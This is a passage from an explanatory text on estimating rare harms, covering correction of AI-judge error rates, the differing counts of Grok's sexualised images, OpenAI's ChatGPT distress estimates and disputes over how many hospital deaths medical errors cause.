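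Checking only flagged items can reveal false alarms but not misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of a classifier that identifies job advertisements for remote work. The auditors drew 1,000 advertisements at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged. Nine were not remote, so about a third of the flags were wrong even though the false-positive rate was 0.9%. The auditors did not read the other 974. On a different set of advertisements, the same classifier missed half of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. The New York team likewise could not detect misses among the files that its first screening had cleared.

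In the extreme case, an automatic check flags nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from its results. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's AI agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality check flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those conversations failed the check because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge's scoring form had boxes for intent, brand voice and personalisation but none for errors in the shopping cart or in confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of 114 such errors under brand voice. Because the developers had asked about tone and service, the judge's answers could not be used to count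 ordering errors.

### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

The usual remedy is to have people label a subset of the conversations and use their labels to correct the AI judge. There are two main ways to do it. One estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the subset and applies the Rogan-Gladen formula. The other, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly:

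$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on everything} - (\text{judge's rate} - \text{human rate on the labelled subset})$$

Suppose an AI judge flags 0.59% of a million conversations, and people read a random sample of 20,000 from the full million. The readers find 20 harmful conversations in the sample, while the judge flags 118. The judge therefore overcounts by 98 in 20,000, or 0.49%, and subtracting that from 0.59% leaves an estimated harm rate of 0.10%. This correction requires the sample to be random, but the auditor doesn't need to know why the judge errs.

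Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Rogan-Gladen formula to AI judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates. In their simulations, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity graded 1,000 answers, and people labelled 200 more. The ordinary 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. In tests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models answered better, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

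An interval can reliably contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference on Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes as the human-labelled subset. The judge's raw scores did worst, and for some pairs of models their 90% intervals never contained the true value. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which gives a weak judge less weight, produced intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide that contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

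That is clearly better than Rogan-Gladen, but no better than leaving the AI judge out. The labelled subsets held only 41 to 49 human votes. By the textbook formula, those votes alone give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added nothing. Lee and colleagues explicitly compared their own method with putting the same human effort into direct labelling. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to do better than direct labelling. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough.

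Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much a judge helps. If people label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of $N$ items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and theirs, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

human labels. In simulations, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 made the human labels go about 1.5 times as far, and 0.6 made them go about 2.3 times as far. Arawjo recommends a judge with a kappa of at least 0.61 and advises against using one below 0.41. But a high kappa is no reason to skip the correction. One simulated judge had a kappa of 0.81, and tests on its raw labels still reported a difference that did not exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

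These experiments mostly concern win rates near one half or scores on a scale, and a judge's errors matter much more when harm is rare. The chatbot judge that is right 99.5% of the time has a kappa of only 0.26 and a $\rho^2$ of 0.14, which makes it too poor to use by Arawjo's standard. Adding its labels to 20,000 human labels would give about the same precision as 23,000 human labels. Without the tuning, prediction-powered inference would give a 95% interval of about 0% to 0.2%, which is wider than the 0.06% to 0.15% estimated from just the 20 harmful conversations that people found.

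If the judge's specificity were 99.95% instead of 99.5%, the 20,000 human labels would be as informative as about 46,000. So an auditor of rare harms gains little from an AI judge until its false-positive rate is well below the harm rate. The auditor can check whether the rate is that low only by having people read many conversations that the judge marked harmless.

The correction also works only if the labelled set is large enough. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of systems that recommend products and films, had only three human labels from which to estimate the specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but the same lack of labels could as easily have produced a plausible figure that was equally unfounded. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for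 authoritarian leanings, handles this better. It repeatedly resamples the human-labelled data along with the model's answers, so that uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens the interval around its corrected rates.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can reuse the labels. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen formula because it stays accurate when harm is more common in one set of conversations than in another, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when sensitivity and specificity change.

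Fiedler had AI judges grade the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma did better by 4.8 percentage points. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the actual gap.

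Model developers change their models often, and a new version may fail in ways the judge has not encountered. Using error rates from last year's labels therefore assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for this year's model. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each model before deciding whether to share labels across models, although this reduces the saving from sharing.

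### Two counts of Grok's images

In January 2026, two organisations used AI classifiers to estimate the harm from sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Their totals differed by 1.2 million. In late December 2025, users of the social network X had begun asking Grok's public account there to undress women and children in real photographs or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly until X restricted the feature on 8 January.

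The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. An AI-assisted analysis found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of which appeared to show children. Scaling these counts up by a factor of 231 gave estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

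Reporters at *The New York Times* ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one that identified images containing women and one that identified sexual images, and checked a selection by hand (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

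| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| Dates of those images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images in the total | 4.6 million over 11 days | 4.4 million over 9 days |
| People who count | women, men and children | women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |
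| 95% sampling interval | 2.97 to 3.03 million | 1.80 to 1.81 million |

The intervals in the last row treat both sets of images as random samples. Sampling error could shift the Center's total by about 30,000 images and the newspaper's by about 6,000, but the two totals differ by 1.2 million. The newspaper's interval is much narrower because it classified 26 times as many images, but that doesn't make its total more accurate.

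The different dates explain little more of the gap. Grok posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. Even if it had posted all of them on the Center's two extra days, and all were sexualised, they would account for about a quarter of the gap.

Most of the gap must therefore come from what each organisation counted and how well its classifier recognised it. The newspaper left out men and children, but children account for only about 23,000 images. Men would have to account for around a million to explain the rest of the gap, which seems unlikely because reports described the images as mainly of women. More plausibly, the two organisations meant different things by "sexualised".

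The Center counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The newspaper's second model had to classify an image as sexual, and the article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to filter sexual content. Such a tool could easily fail to flag a woman in a bikini, and bikinis were among the most common requests.

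Classifier error adds further uncertainty. The Center reported an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, so the same score can come from flagging too much or too little. If the classifier caught every sexualised image, about 10% of its flags would be false and the true total would be 2.7 million. If every flag was correct, it would have missed about 10% of the cases and the total would be 3.3 million. That range is ten times as wide as the sampling interval, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about the Center's definition.

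The estimate for children is less reliable. Its sampling interval, about 19,000 to 28,000, is reasonably narrow for a count of 101. But those 101 images are only 0.5% of the sample, so a classifier that wrongly labelled one image in 200 as a sexualised child would have produced about 100 of them with no real cases. The overall F1 score doesn't measure this error, because it describes the classifier's performance on a category that makes up two-thirds of the images. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether people looked at all 101 images, and on how many children the classifier missed or took for adults. People also have difficulty judging from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

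News reports then changed the meaning of the totals again. heise's *Analyses* put both estimates under a headline about "sexualized deepfakes", a term for realistic fake images of actual people. The Center's definition, as Conger and colleagues report it, depends on what an image shows, not on whether the person exists or had agreed to it. Many of the images clearly were of real women who had not agreed, and some of the women said so in public, but neither organisation estimated how many of the three million images were of such women.

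The two totals could both be right, since at least 1.8 million images of women could be part of three million images of everyone. The organisations could have checked this with little work by having people label the same 1,000 random images under both definitions and running both classifiers on those images. They could then have estimated how much of the gap came from the definitions and how much from the classifiers' mistakes.

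## Whether the error caused the harm

Reviewers can see from a patient's file that a doctor made an error and that the patient then died. To say that the error killed the patient, they must also judge what would have happened without it. They can't observe this even if they agree about every file, and many hospital patients are close to death before anyone makes a mistake.

### The missing comparison group

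McDonald, Weiner and Hui (2000), in *Deaths due to medical errors are exaggerated in Institute of Medicine report*, objected that the hospital studies gave no basis for that judgement. Clement McDonald, who directed the Regenstrief Institute at Indiana University's medical school, and his colleagues pointed out that the New York team had published nothing about the patients' baseline risk, meaning their risk of dying without an adverse event, or about deaths in a comparison group. Their main argument, quoted in the trade-press article *IOM error report called exaggerated, inaccurate*, was that saying adverse events caused death in 13.6% of the patients who had them is "tantamount to the assertion that there would be no deaths" among similar patients who avoided them.

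McDonald and colleagues objected to the committee's comparison with road deaths because many hospital patients will die however careful the staff are. According to a summary in *Journal Reviews* (2015), they added that the committee had left out two limitations. The New York team had said only that adverse events caused the deaths "at least in part", and the Colorado and Utah team had reported what share of patients with adverse events died, without giving the cause. McDonald's group concluded that the number of deaths above the baseline "could be very small".

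Leape, whose reply appeared in the same issue, describes the calculation behind that conclusion. McDonald and colleagues calculated the death rate among patients whose files had met at least one of the 18 screening criteria, whom they called the "high-severity group". They counted 1,069 deaths. Leape doesn't give the size of the group, but if it was the 7,817 files that the New York team flagged, the death rate was 13.7%. The rate for patients with an adverse event was 13.6%, or 173 deaths among 1,278 patients according to *Patient Safety Alert-University study identifies problems with IOM report* (2000), so on these figures adverse events added nothing to the risk of death.

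Using all 30,121 patients in the sample as the comparison group gives a very different answer. The same 1,069 deaths are 3.5% of that group. With 3.5% as the baseline, about three-quarters of the deaths in the adverse event group are extra, and the committee's estimate of 98,000 falls to about 72,000 instead of zero. But 3.5% is surely too low a baseline for patients with adverse events, because they were older than the rest. Leape and colleagues reported that people over 64 made up 27% of New York's hospital patients and had 43% of the adverse events.

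### Leape's reply

Leape first denied that the flagged patients were a high-severity group. A fever on the day of discharge was enough to flag a file, and many of the flagged patients were not very sick. A patient who recovered from a heart attack, a stroke or major surgery without complications met none of the criteria for flagging.

Leape then distinguished risk factors from screening criteria. A risk factor, such as diabetes, comes before the bad outcome and makes it more likely. Most of the screening criteria were signs that something had already gone wrong, and he counted ten of the 18 as adverse events themselves. Researchers who choose comparison patients because their care went badly will find a high death rate among them, which makes adverse events look less dangerous than they are. Leape overstated this slightly when he called all the criteria consequences, since the first on his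 list, a hospital stay in the previous year, comes before the injury and probably identifies sicker people.

His best point was that death was itself a screening criterion. Every patient who died was therefore in the flagged group, however healthy they had been on arrival. If death had been the only criterion, everyone in the comparison group would be dead, and the calculation would find no excess mortality even if errors had killed half of them. Leape wanted the death rate among patients who met some other criterion, but the New York team had not collected it. The difference could be large. If half of the 1,069 had met no other criterion, removing them would cut the group's death rate from 13.7% to 7.3%. (Leape wrote that most of them had met no other criterion, and then, three sentences later, that nobody knew.)

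The calculation has another flaw, which Leape didn't mention. The 13.6% includes only deaths that reviewers blamed at least partly on the adverse event, while the 13.7% includes deaths from any cause. A patient who caught a wound infection and then died of an unrelated cancer would count only toward the 13.7%. So subtracting one figure from the other removes unrelated deaths that the reviewers had already tried to leave out. The subtraction would make more sense for Colorado and Utah if McDonald and colleagues were right that the investigators there had reported deaths regardless of cause.

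The estimate of almost no excess deaths therefore fails, but the objection behind it is still sound. An injury can contribute to the death of someone who would have died that week anyway, and the reviewers' phrase "at least in part" includes such cases. Leape conceded that nobody could calculate excess mortality from the New York data, and that hindsight bias, the tendency to blame a decision once the bad outcome is known, may have inflated the number of deaths.

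He denied that many of the deaths were inevitable, citing his own review of the negligent deaths, which were most of the deaths from error. In 14% of them, the patient was severely ill and the adverse event "tipped the balance". In the other 86%, the error was a major factor in the death. His examples include a patient who bled from a ruptured spleen that nobody recognised, and one who died of infection after doctors left signs of a blocked intestine untreated for more than 24 hours.

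These cases make it hard to believe that the true number is close to zero. But the 86% comes from unpublished data, and Leape knew how each case had ended. An error can also be a "major factor" in a death that would have happened without it. In another of his examples, a patient with an irregular heartbeat had a stroke after doctors failed to prescribe a drug against blood clots. If such a drug prevents two strokes in three, one in three of the untreated patients who have a stroke would have had it even with the drug. A reviewer can't tell which patients those are, and can reasonably call the omission a major factor in every case.

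Leape also argued that the study had excluded terminally ill patients. His colleague Thomas Nolan, a statistician, told *Patient Safety Alert* that the whole dispute depended on whether the researchers had excluded the very sick, and that they had done so. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 1991 warning by Brennan and colleagues, including Leape, that many of the patients who died were already gravely ill.

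His strongest evidence on cause came from outside the New York study. About 500,000 surgical wound infections occur in US hospitals each year, and a study with a comparison group had found that such infections raise the death rate by 4.3 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives about 20,000 deaths a year from these infections alone, although it doesn't show how many of the infections better care would have prevented.

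Finally, Leape asked why it should matter that some of the patients would have died anyway. In his 2001 article, which also criticized the question about three-month survival, he wrote that the purpose of studying accidents is to prevent the next one, not to "bring back the dead". He is right when a hospital is deciding which mistakes to fix, since the same mistake could kill a healthier patient tomorrow. But the committee had told the public how many people die *as a result of* errors, and that claim is partly about whether those people would otherwise have lived.

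### Subtracting the baseline

Attributable harm is the harm that would not have happened without the exposure, which can be an error, a drug or a chatbot:

$$\text{attributable harm} = \text{observed harm} - \text{harm expected without the exposure}$$

The first term is a count, but the second has to be estimated because it describes something that did not happen. A drug trial shows how much depends on that estimate. *Relationship of incorrect dosing of fibrinolytic therapy and clinical outcomes* (2005) re-examined a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs, alteplase and tenecteplase, in 16,949 heart attack patients. To keep the trial blind, doctors gave each patient one real drug and a placebo version of the other. They gave the wrong dose to 4.9% of patients who got real alteplase and 4.6% of patients who got its placebo.

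| Dose of alteplase | Died within 30 days, real drug | Died within 30 days, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Too high | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Too low | 19.5% | 23.5% |

Of every 1,000 patients who received too much of the real drug, about 98 died. A reviewer who read their files and blamed the overdose for every death would report 98 deaths from error. An analyst who used correctly dosed patients as the baseline would expect 54 deaths and attribute the other 44 to the overdose. But among patients who received too much placebo, 100 per 1,000 died, and an overdose of an inactive substance can't kill anyone. With these patients as the baseline, the estimate is −2 deaths from the overdose, or none after allowing for chance.

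The dosing errors mostly happened to patients who were already at greater risk because they were older, lighter and in worse condition on arrival. This is called confounding, where another factor, here the patient's frailty, makes both the error and the death more likely. The trial shows that patients who suffer an error can die at almost twice the usual rate even when the error killed none of them. It doesn't show that dosing errors are safe in general, and a missed ruptured spleen is clearly more dangerous than a slightly wrong dose.

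Researchers can rarely compare an error with a placebo, so they usually have to adjust for how sick the patients were. In *Excess Mortality Caused by Medical Injury*, Meurer, Yang and colleagues (2006) searched the diagnosis codes of all 562,317 patients, excluding healthy newborns, discharged from Wisconsin's acute-care hospitals in 2002. They found a code for a medical injury, whether or not anyone had made an error, for 13.8% of them. Of the injured patients, 3.14% died, compared with 2.13% of the others. Scaled up to the whole country, the difference came to 45,600 deaths a year, close to the committee's lower total.

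The injured patients were older and had more underlying diseases. After adjusting for this, Meurer and colleagues estimated 19,400 excess deaths nationwide. That figure depends on their choice to count only injuries from procedures and from devices such as implants, the two kinds still linked to a significantly higher risk of death. For all injuries together, the adjusted odds of death were 2% lower than for uninjured patients, with an interval from 9% lower to 6% higher. The top of that interval corresponds to only about 8,000 deaths nationwide.

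Injuries from drugs pulled the overall figure down, since patients with one of these codes had 27% lower odds of dying. Drug reactions don't prevent deaths, so the difference must have another explanation. The billing form had room for only a limited number of diagnoses, and Meurer and colleagues suspected that hospitals listed a rash or nausea mainly for patients who had little else wrong with them. They found that drug injury codes did become rarer once a patient had more than eight diagnoses. Having a comparison group therefore doesn't guarantee the right baseline. The usual problem is that the injured group is sicker to begin with, but here the comparison group was sicker.

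The Wisconsin study can't settle the argument between McDonald and Leape either, because its codes don't cover delayed diagnoses or failures to treat, and all of Leape's examples were of these kinds.

Hindsight bias is easier to avoid. *The impact of adverse events in the intensive care unit* (Forster, Kyeremanteng and colleagues, 2008) followed 207 patients in an Ottawa intensive care unit. A nurse looked for possible injuries every weekday, and each week a panel decided which ones medical care had caused. Only two patients had died by the time the panel judged their cases, so the outcome could rarely influence its members.

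After adjustment for how sick they were, patients with an adverse event died at 0.93 times the rate of other patients. The interval ran from 0.44 to 1.98, so the events could have halved or doubled the risk of death. With only 40 injured patients, the study was too small to measure an effect on deaths, but it did find an effect on length of stay. Injured patients spent a median of 52 days in hospital, and the researchers' model predicted 21 days for the same patients without the injury, so the attributable harm was about 31 days.

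### ChatGPT users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The estimates are shares of the users active in a given week and shares of messages. The last column multiplies the user shares by 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
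|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The definitions also differ within the row on suicide. The user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. News outlets did the multiplication immediately, and TechBriefly put the total in its headline, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

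OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It added in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The company didn't publish its detection system's sensitivity or specificity, so nobody outside can correct the estimates.

The same announcement reports that expert clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. This doesn't support the 0.15% figure, because the clinicians weren't judging whether users were suicidal or psychotic. The agreement is also only moderate. If the clinicians approved of about half of the responses, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54.

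Even perfect detection would count everyone in distress, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. The 1.2 million may include someone who was planning suicide before opening the app, someone the chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line, and someone whose plans it encouraged. All three count equally towards the 0.15%, which, like a hospital's death rate, doesn't separate cases by cause.

OpenAI writes that emotional distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will include some of it. This is true, but it doesn't show that the product is harmless. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and 1,400 per million would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT. The attributable harm is then 100 per million, or 80,000 people a week across 800 million users. If the baseline is 1,600 per million, ChatGPT has prevented 80,000 cases. The observed rate of 0.15%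 is equally consistent with both. It also leaves out people who were harmed by ChatGPT but never wrote about it there.

A chatbot can cause serious harm even if the measured difference is zero. If it pushes 300 people into a crisis and helps 300 others out of one, the total stays the same. Auditors can look for such harm by estimating the effect separately for groups who may respond differently, such as teenagers or people with a history of psychosis.

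Bad responses are a more direct measure of harm than user distress, because the company controls them. OpenAI estimated that its update to the GPT-5 model cut responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't say how common they had been. On a set of difficult test conversations, the new model still fell short 9% of the time. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million users to get 108,000 people would be meaningless, because OpenAI chose those conversations as ones likely to make the model fail and warned that the error rates don't represent normal use.

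### Designs that supply a baseline

A randomised trial gives the most reliable baseline. If chance decides who gets the chatbot, the people with and without it should be equally troubled at the start, and a later difference between them is attributable to the chatbot or to luck. Rare harms require very large trials, however. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate $p_1$ to a rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

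$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. If 0.15% of people would be planning suicide anyway, a trial needs about 16,000 people in each group to detect a doubling, but 1.1 million in each to detect a 10% increase. A university could perhaps run the smaller trial. Only a company with a huge user base could run the larger one, and a 10% increase across 800 million users would be 120,000 people a week.

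The choice of outcome matters as much as the size. People without the chatbot produce no conversations to search for signs of distress, so the researchers need a measure from outside the product, such as a questionnaire or hospital records. A company can avoid this problem by randomly giving users one of two versions of its model, but then it learns only which version is worse. Even that result could be misleading, because a warmer model may lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the measured rate of distress without making anyone more distressed.

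Companies can get some of the same information from a staggered release, in which a feature reaches some places before others. The places still waiting show what would have happened anyway:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{early}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{late}}$$

Suppose emergency visits for psychosis rise from 50 to 56 per 100,000 people in the countries that get a feature in March, and from 60 to 63 in those that wait until June. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 3 per 100,000 people. If only a tenth of the population uses the feature, that is 30 per 100,000 users. The estimate assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' earlier trends. A company that releases a feature everywhere on the same day permanently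 loses this comparison.

When neither design is possible, an auditor can fall back on population statistics. If $N_g$ users belong to group $g$, defined by age, sex and country, and people in that group normally suffer the harm at a rate $b_g$, then

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_g N_g\, b_g$$

This is the weakest of the designs, because loneliness or a crisis may lead people to use a chatbot. Users would then have an above-average rate of distress even if the chatbot had no effect on them, just as frail patients had more dosing errors.

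Comparing a weekly rate with an annual one can also mislead. Suppose that 1% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If each of them is at risk for one week, the baseline is about 0.02% of adults in any week, and OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% is far above it. If each is at risk for eight weeks, the baseline is about 0.15%, and OpenAI's figure matches it. Not everyone who is planning suicide tells a chatbot, so even a match could mean that the true rate among users is well above the baseline.

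## Applying a rate to people and uses that were not sampled

Even if reviewers recognise every error and blame it only for the deaths it caused, their rate describes only the kinds of patient whose files they read. Some kinds of patient are far more likely to die in hospital than others. In 2010, 16.5% of patients admitted to US hospitals with respiratory failure died there, compared with 3.1% of those admitted with heart disease and 2.0% of all patients, according to *Trends in Inpatient Hospital Deaths* (Hall, Levant and DeFrances, 2013).

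A national total is a sum over such groups:

$$\text{total harm} = \sum_g N_g\, r_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the size of group $g$ in the whole population and $r_g$ is the harm rate in that group. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the sample, the sample's overall rate is $\sum_g s_g r_g$. Multiplying that rate by the whole population $N$ misses the true total by

$$\text{error} = N \sum_g \left(s_g - \frac{N_g}{N}\right) r_g$$

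The error is zero if the sample has the same mix of groups as the population, or if every group has the same rate. Otherwise it is zero only by luck, and a bigger sample with the same wrong mix doesn't reduce it.

### Medicare patients and everyone else

*Adverse Events in Hospitals* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2010), one of the studies behind the later, larger hospital totals, used a random sample of 780 patients from the nearly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Adverse events contributed to the deaths of 12 of the 780, or 1.54%. The office estimated that about 15,000 Medicare patients died this way that month, with an interval from 8,600 to 27,000. It made no estimate for anyone outside Medicare.

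In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) multiplied the death rate per hospital stay by 44%, the share of events that reviewers had judged preventable, and got 0.62%. They applied this rate to all 35.4 million US admissions, which gave 219,579 deaths a year, one of the four estimates they averaged.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods objected that Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to give birth. Childbirth is the most common reason for a hospital stay in the United States, accounting for about 10% of stays. They raised the same objection about psychiatric patients, rehabilitation and stays of less than 24 hours.

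Deliveries account for little of the overestimate. If none of those patients died from a medical error, the total would fall by about 22,000. The bigger problem is applying the rate to all the other patients under 65. The inspector general's figures imply about 13 million Medicare stays a year, which leaves about 22.5 million other stays. At a rate of 0.62%, medical errors would kill about 140,000 patients in those stays.

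But only 27% of the people who die in US hospitals are under 65, or about 193,000 in 2010 by Hall and colleagues' figures. The calculation therefore implies, implausibly, that errors cause nearly three-quarters of hospital deaths among patients under 65, compared with about 15% among older patients.

If preventable deaths instead have the same age split as hospital deaths in general, the 80,000 or so among Medicare patients would imply about 110,000 nationwide, half of what Makary and Daniel calculated. This correction is rough, since some people on Medicare are under 65, and it relies on the same 12 deaths. But it needs only one extra number, which the government had already published.

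### Starting from deaths instead of admissions

The total also depends on whether the auditor calculates the rate per admission or per death. The New York reviewers attributed deaths to error in about 0.29% of hospital stays, and these deaths made up about 8% of all hospital deaths. Applying the 0.29% to 33.6 million admissions gives the 1999 committee's figure of 98,000 deaths, while applying the 8% to the 776,000 people who died in US hospitals in 2000 gives 62,000.

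The totals of 98,000 and 62,000 use the same judgements by the same reviewers. They differ because about 3.5% of the patients in the New York sample died, compared with 2.5% of US hospital patients in 2000. If hospitals had become better at keeping patients alive since 1984, errors were probably killing fewer of them too, and 62,000 is the better estimate. If more dying patients were going home or to a hospice, errors could have been killing as large a share of admissions as before, and 98,000 could still be right.

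Researchers who set out to count avoidable deaths usually start from deaths. The largest such study in England is *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015). The team randomly chose 34 of England's 141 acute hospital trusts (National Health Service organisations that each run one or more hospitals) from across the range of official death rates. It then drew 100 deaths at random from each trust, excluding obstetric, psychiatric and child patients.

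Sixty-seven experienced doctors reviewed the files and discussed every death that seemed at all avoidable with an expert. They judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6% (95% interval 3.0% to 4.3%), had more than a 50% chance of being avoidable.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods used this rate to check the American totals. About 700,000 people die in US hospitals each year, so a rate of 3.6% gives about 25,000 preventable deaths. Makary and Daniel's total is ten times that number. For it to be correct, more than a third of all hospital deaths would have to be preventable.

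The check depends on the 50% threshold. Hogan and colleagues published the number of deaths at each level of confidence, so a reader can try a different threshold.

| Reviewers' judgement | Deaths out of 3,400 | Share | Applied to 700,000 US hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of avoidability, or definitely avoidable | 49 | 1.4% | 10,000 |
| More than 50% likely to be avoidable | 123 | 3.6% | 25,000 |
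| Any evidence of avoidability, however slight | 339 | 10.0% | 70,000 |

Even the loosest threshold gives a total well below 200,000, but that total is within the 1999 committee's range. The English data are therefore much stronger evidence against the later totals than against the committee's estimate.

Sampling deaths rather than admissions also makes better use of the reviewers' time. The English team reviewed 3,400 deaths and judged 123 of them avoidable. A random sample of 3,400 admissions with a death rate of 2% would include only about 68 deaths, and reviewers would judge only two or three of those avoidable. Someone auditing AI harms could similarly sample people admitted to hospital with psychosis, for example, and check how often a chatbot had played a part.

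Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, pooled eight studies of hospital deaths, including the English one. Reviewers had examined 12,503 deaths, either consecutive or chosen at random. The pooled rate of preventable deaths was 3.1%, with an interval from 2.2% to 4.1%. Rodwin and colleagues applied this rate to the 715,000 hospital deaths in the United States in 2010 and estimated 22,165 preventable deaths a year. Applying the interval to the same total gives a range of about 16,000 to 29,000.

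That interval is too narrow for a claim about the United States. It describes the average rate across eight studies from Britain, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada. The individual rates ran from 1.4% to 4.4%, and Rodwin and colleagues attributed 84% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. If the American rate is within that range, the total could be anywhere from 10,000 to 31,000. The rate could also be outside the range, because nobody knows whether American hospitals resemble the ones studied.

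Rodwin and colleagues rightly left another eight studies out of the pool because they covered only selected kinds of death. Their rates ranged from 0.5% to 26.9%. The highest came from a study of 182 deaths from heart attacks, strokes and pneumonia at 12 American hospitals, some of which were chosen because they were outliers. Applying that rate to all US hospital deaths would give 192,000 preventable deaths a year.

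The paper also estimates that up to 7,150 of the preventable deaths each year are among patients who could have expected to live more than three months. This figure seems to be based on five deaths at one Canadian hospital, reported in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017). Five of 480 deaths is 1.0%, and 1.0% of 715,000 is 7,150. The sampling interval for five cases would put the total between about 2,400 and 17,000. Yale University described these patients as "previously healthy people" in its press release, *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows* (Hathaway, 2020), although the estimate would also include someone with a year to live.

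### Is the gap due to the country or the method?

Supporters of the higher totals have objected to using foreign rates at all. Medical Xpress' *Preventing hospital-related deaths due to medical errors* (2017) describes a commentary in which Kevin Kavanagh, of the patient group Health Watch USA, and his colleagues rejected an estimate of 25,000 deaths based on British data. They argued that Britain has an integrated national health service, while the American system is fragmented and has little central control.

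The objection is reasonable, and Rodwin and colleagues concede that the lack of American studies is a limitation. But Kavanagh and colleagues defend totals above 200,000, which come from applying rates from Medicare patients, or from ten hospitals in North Carolina, to the whole country. If they reject Rodwin's extrapolation for using the wrong population, they need to check the ones they defend for the same problem.

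Data from Norway can help separate the two explanations, because researchers there have used both methods. *Adverse events and in-hospital mortality* (Flaatten, Brattebø and colleagues, 2017) describes a national safety campaign in which reviewers sampled admissions in 2010. Adverse events had contributed to death in 0.66% of the sampled admissions. Scaled up to the whole country, that rate gave 4,500 deaths, or 34% of all hospital deaths.

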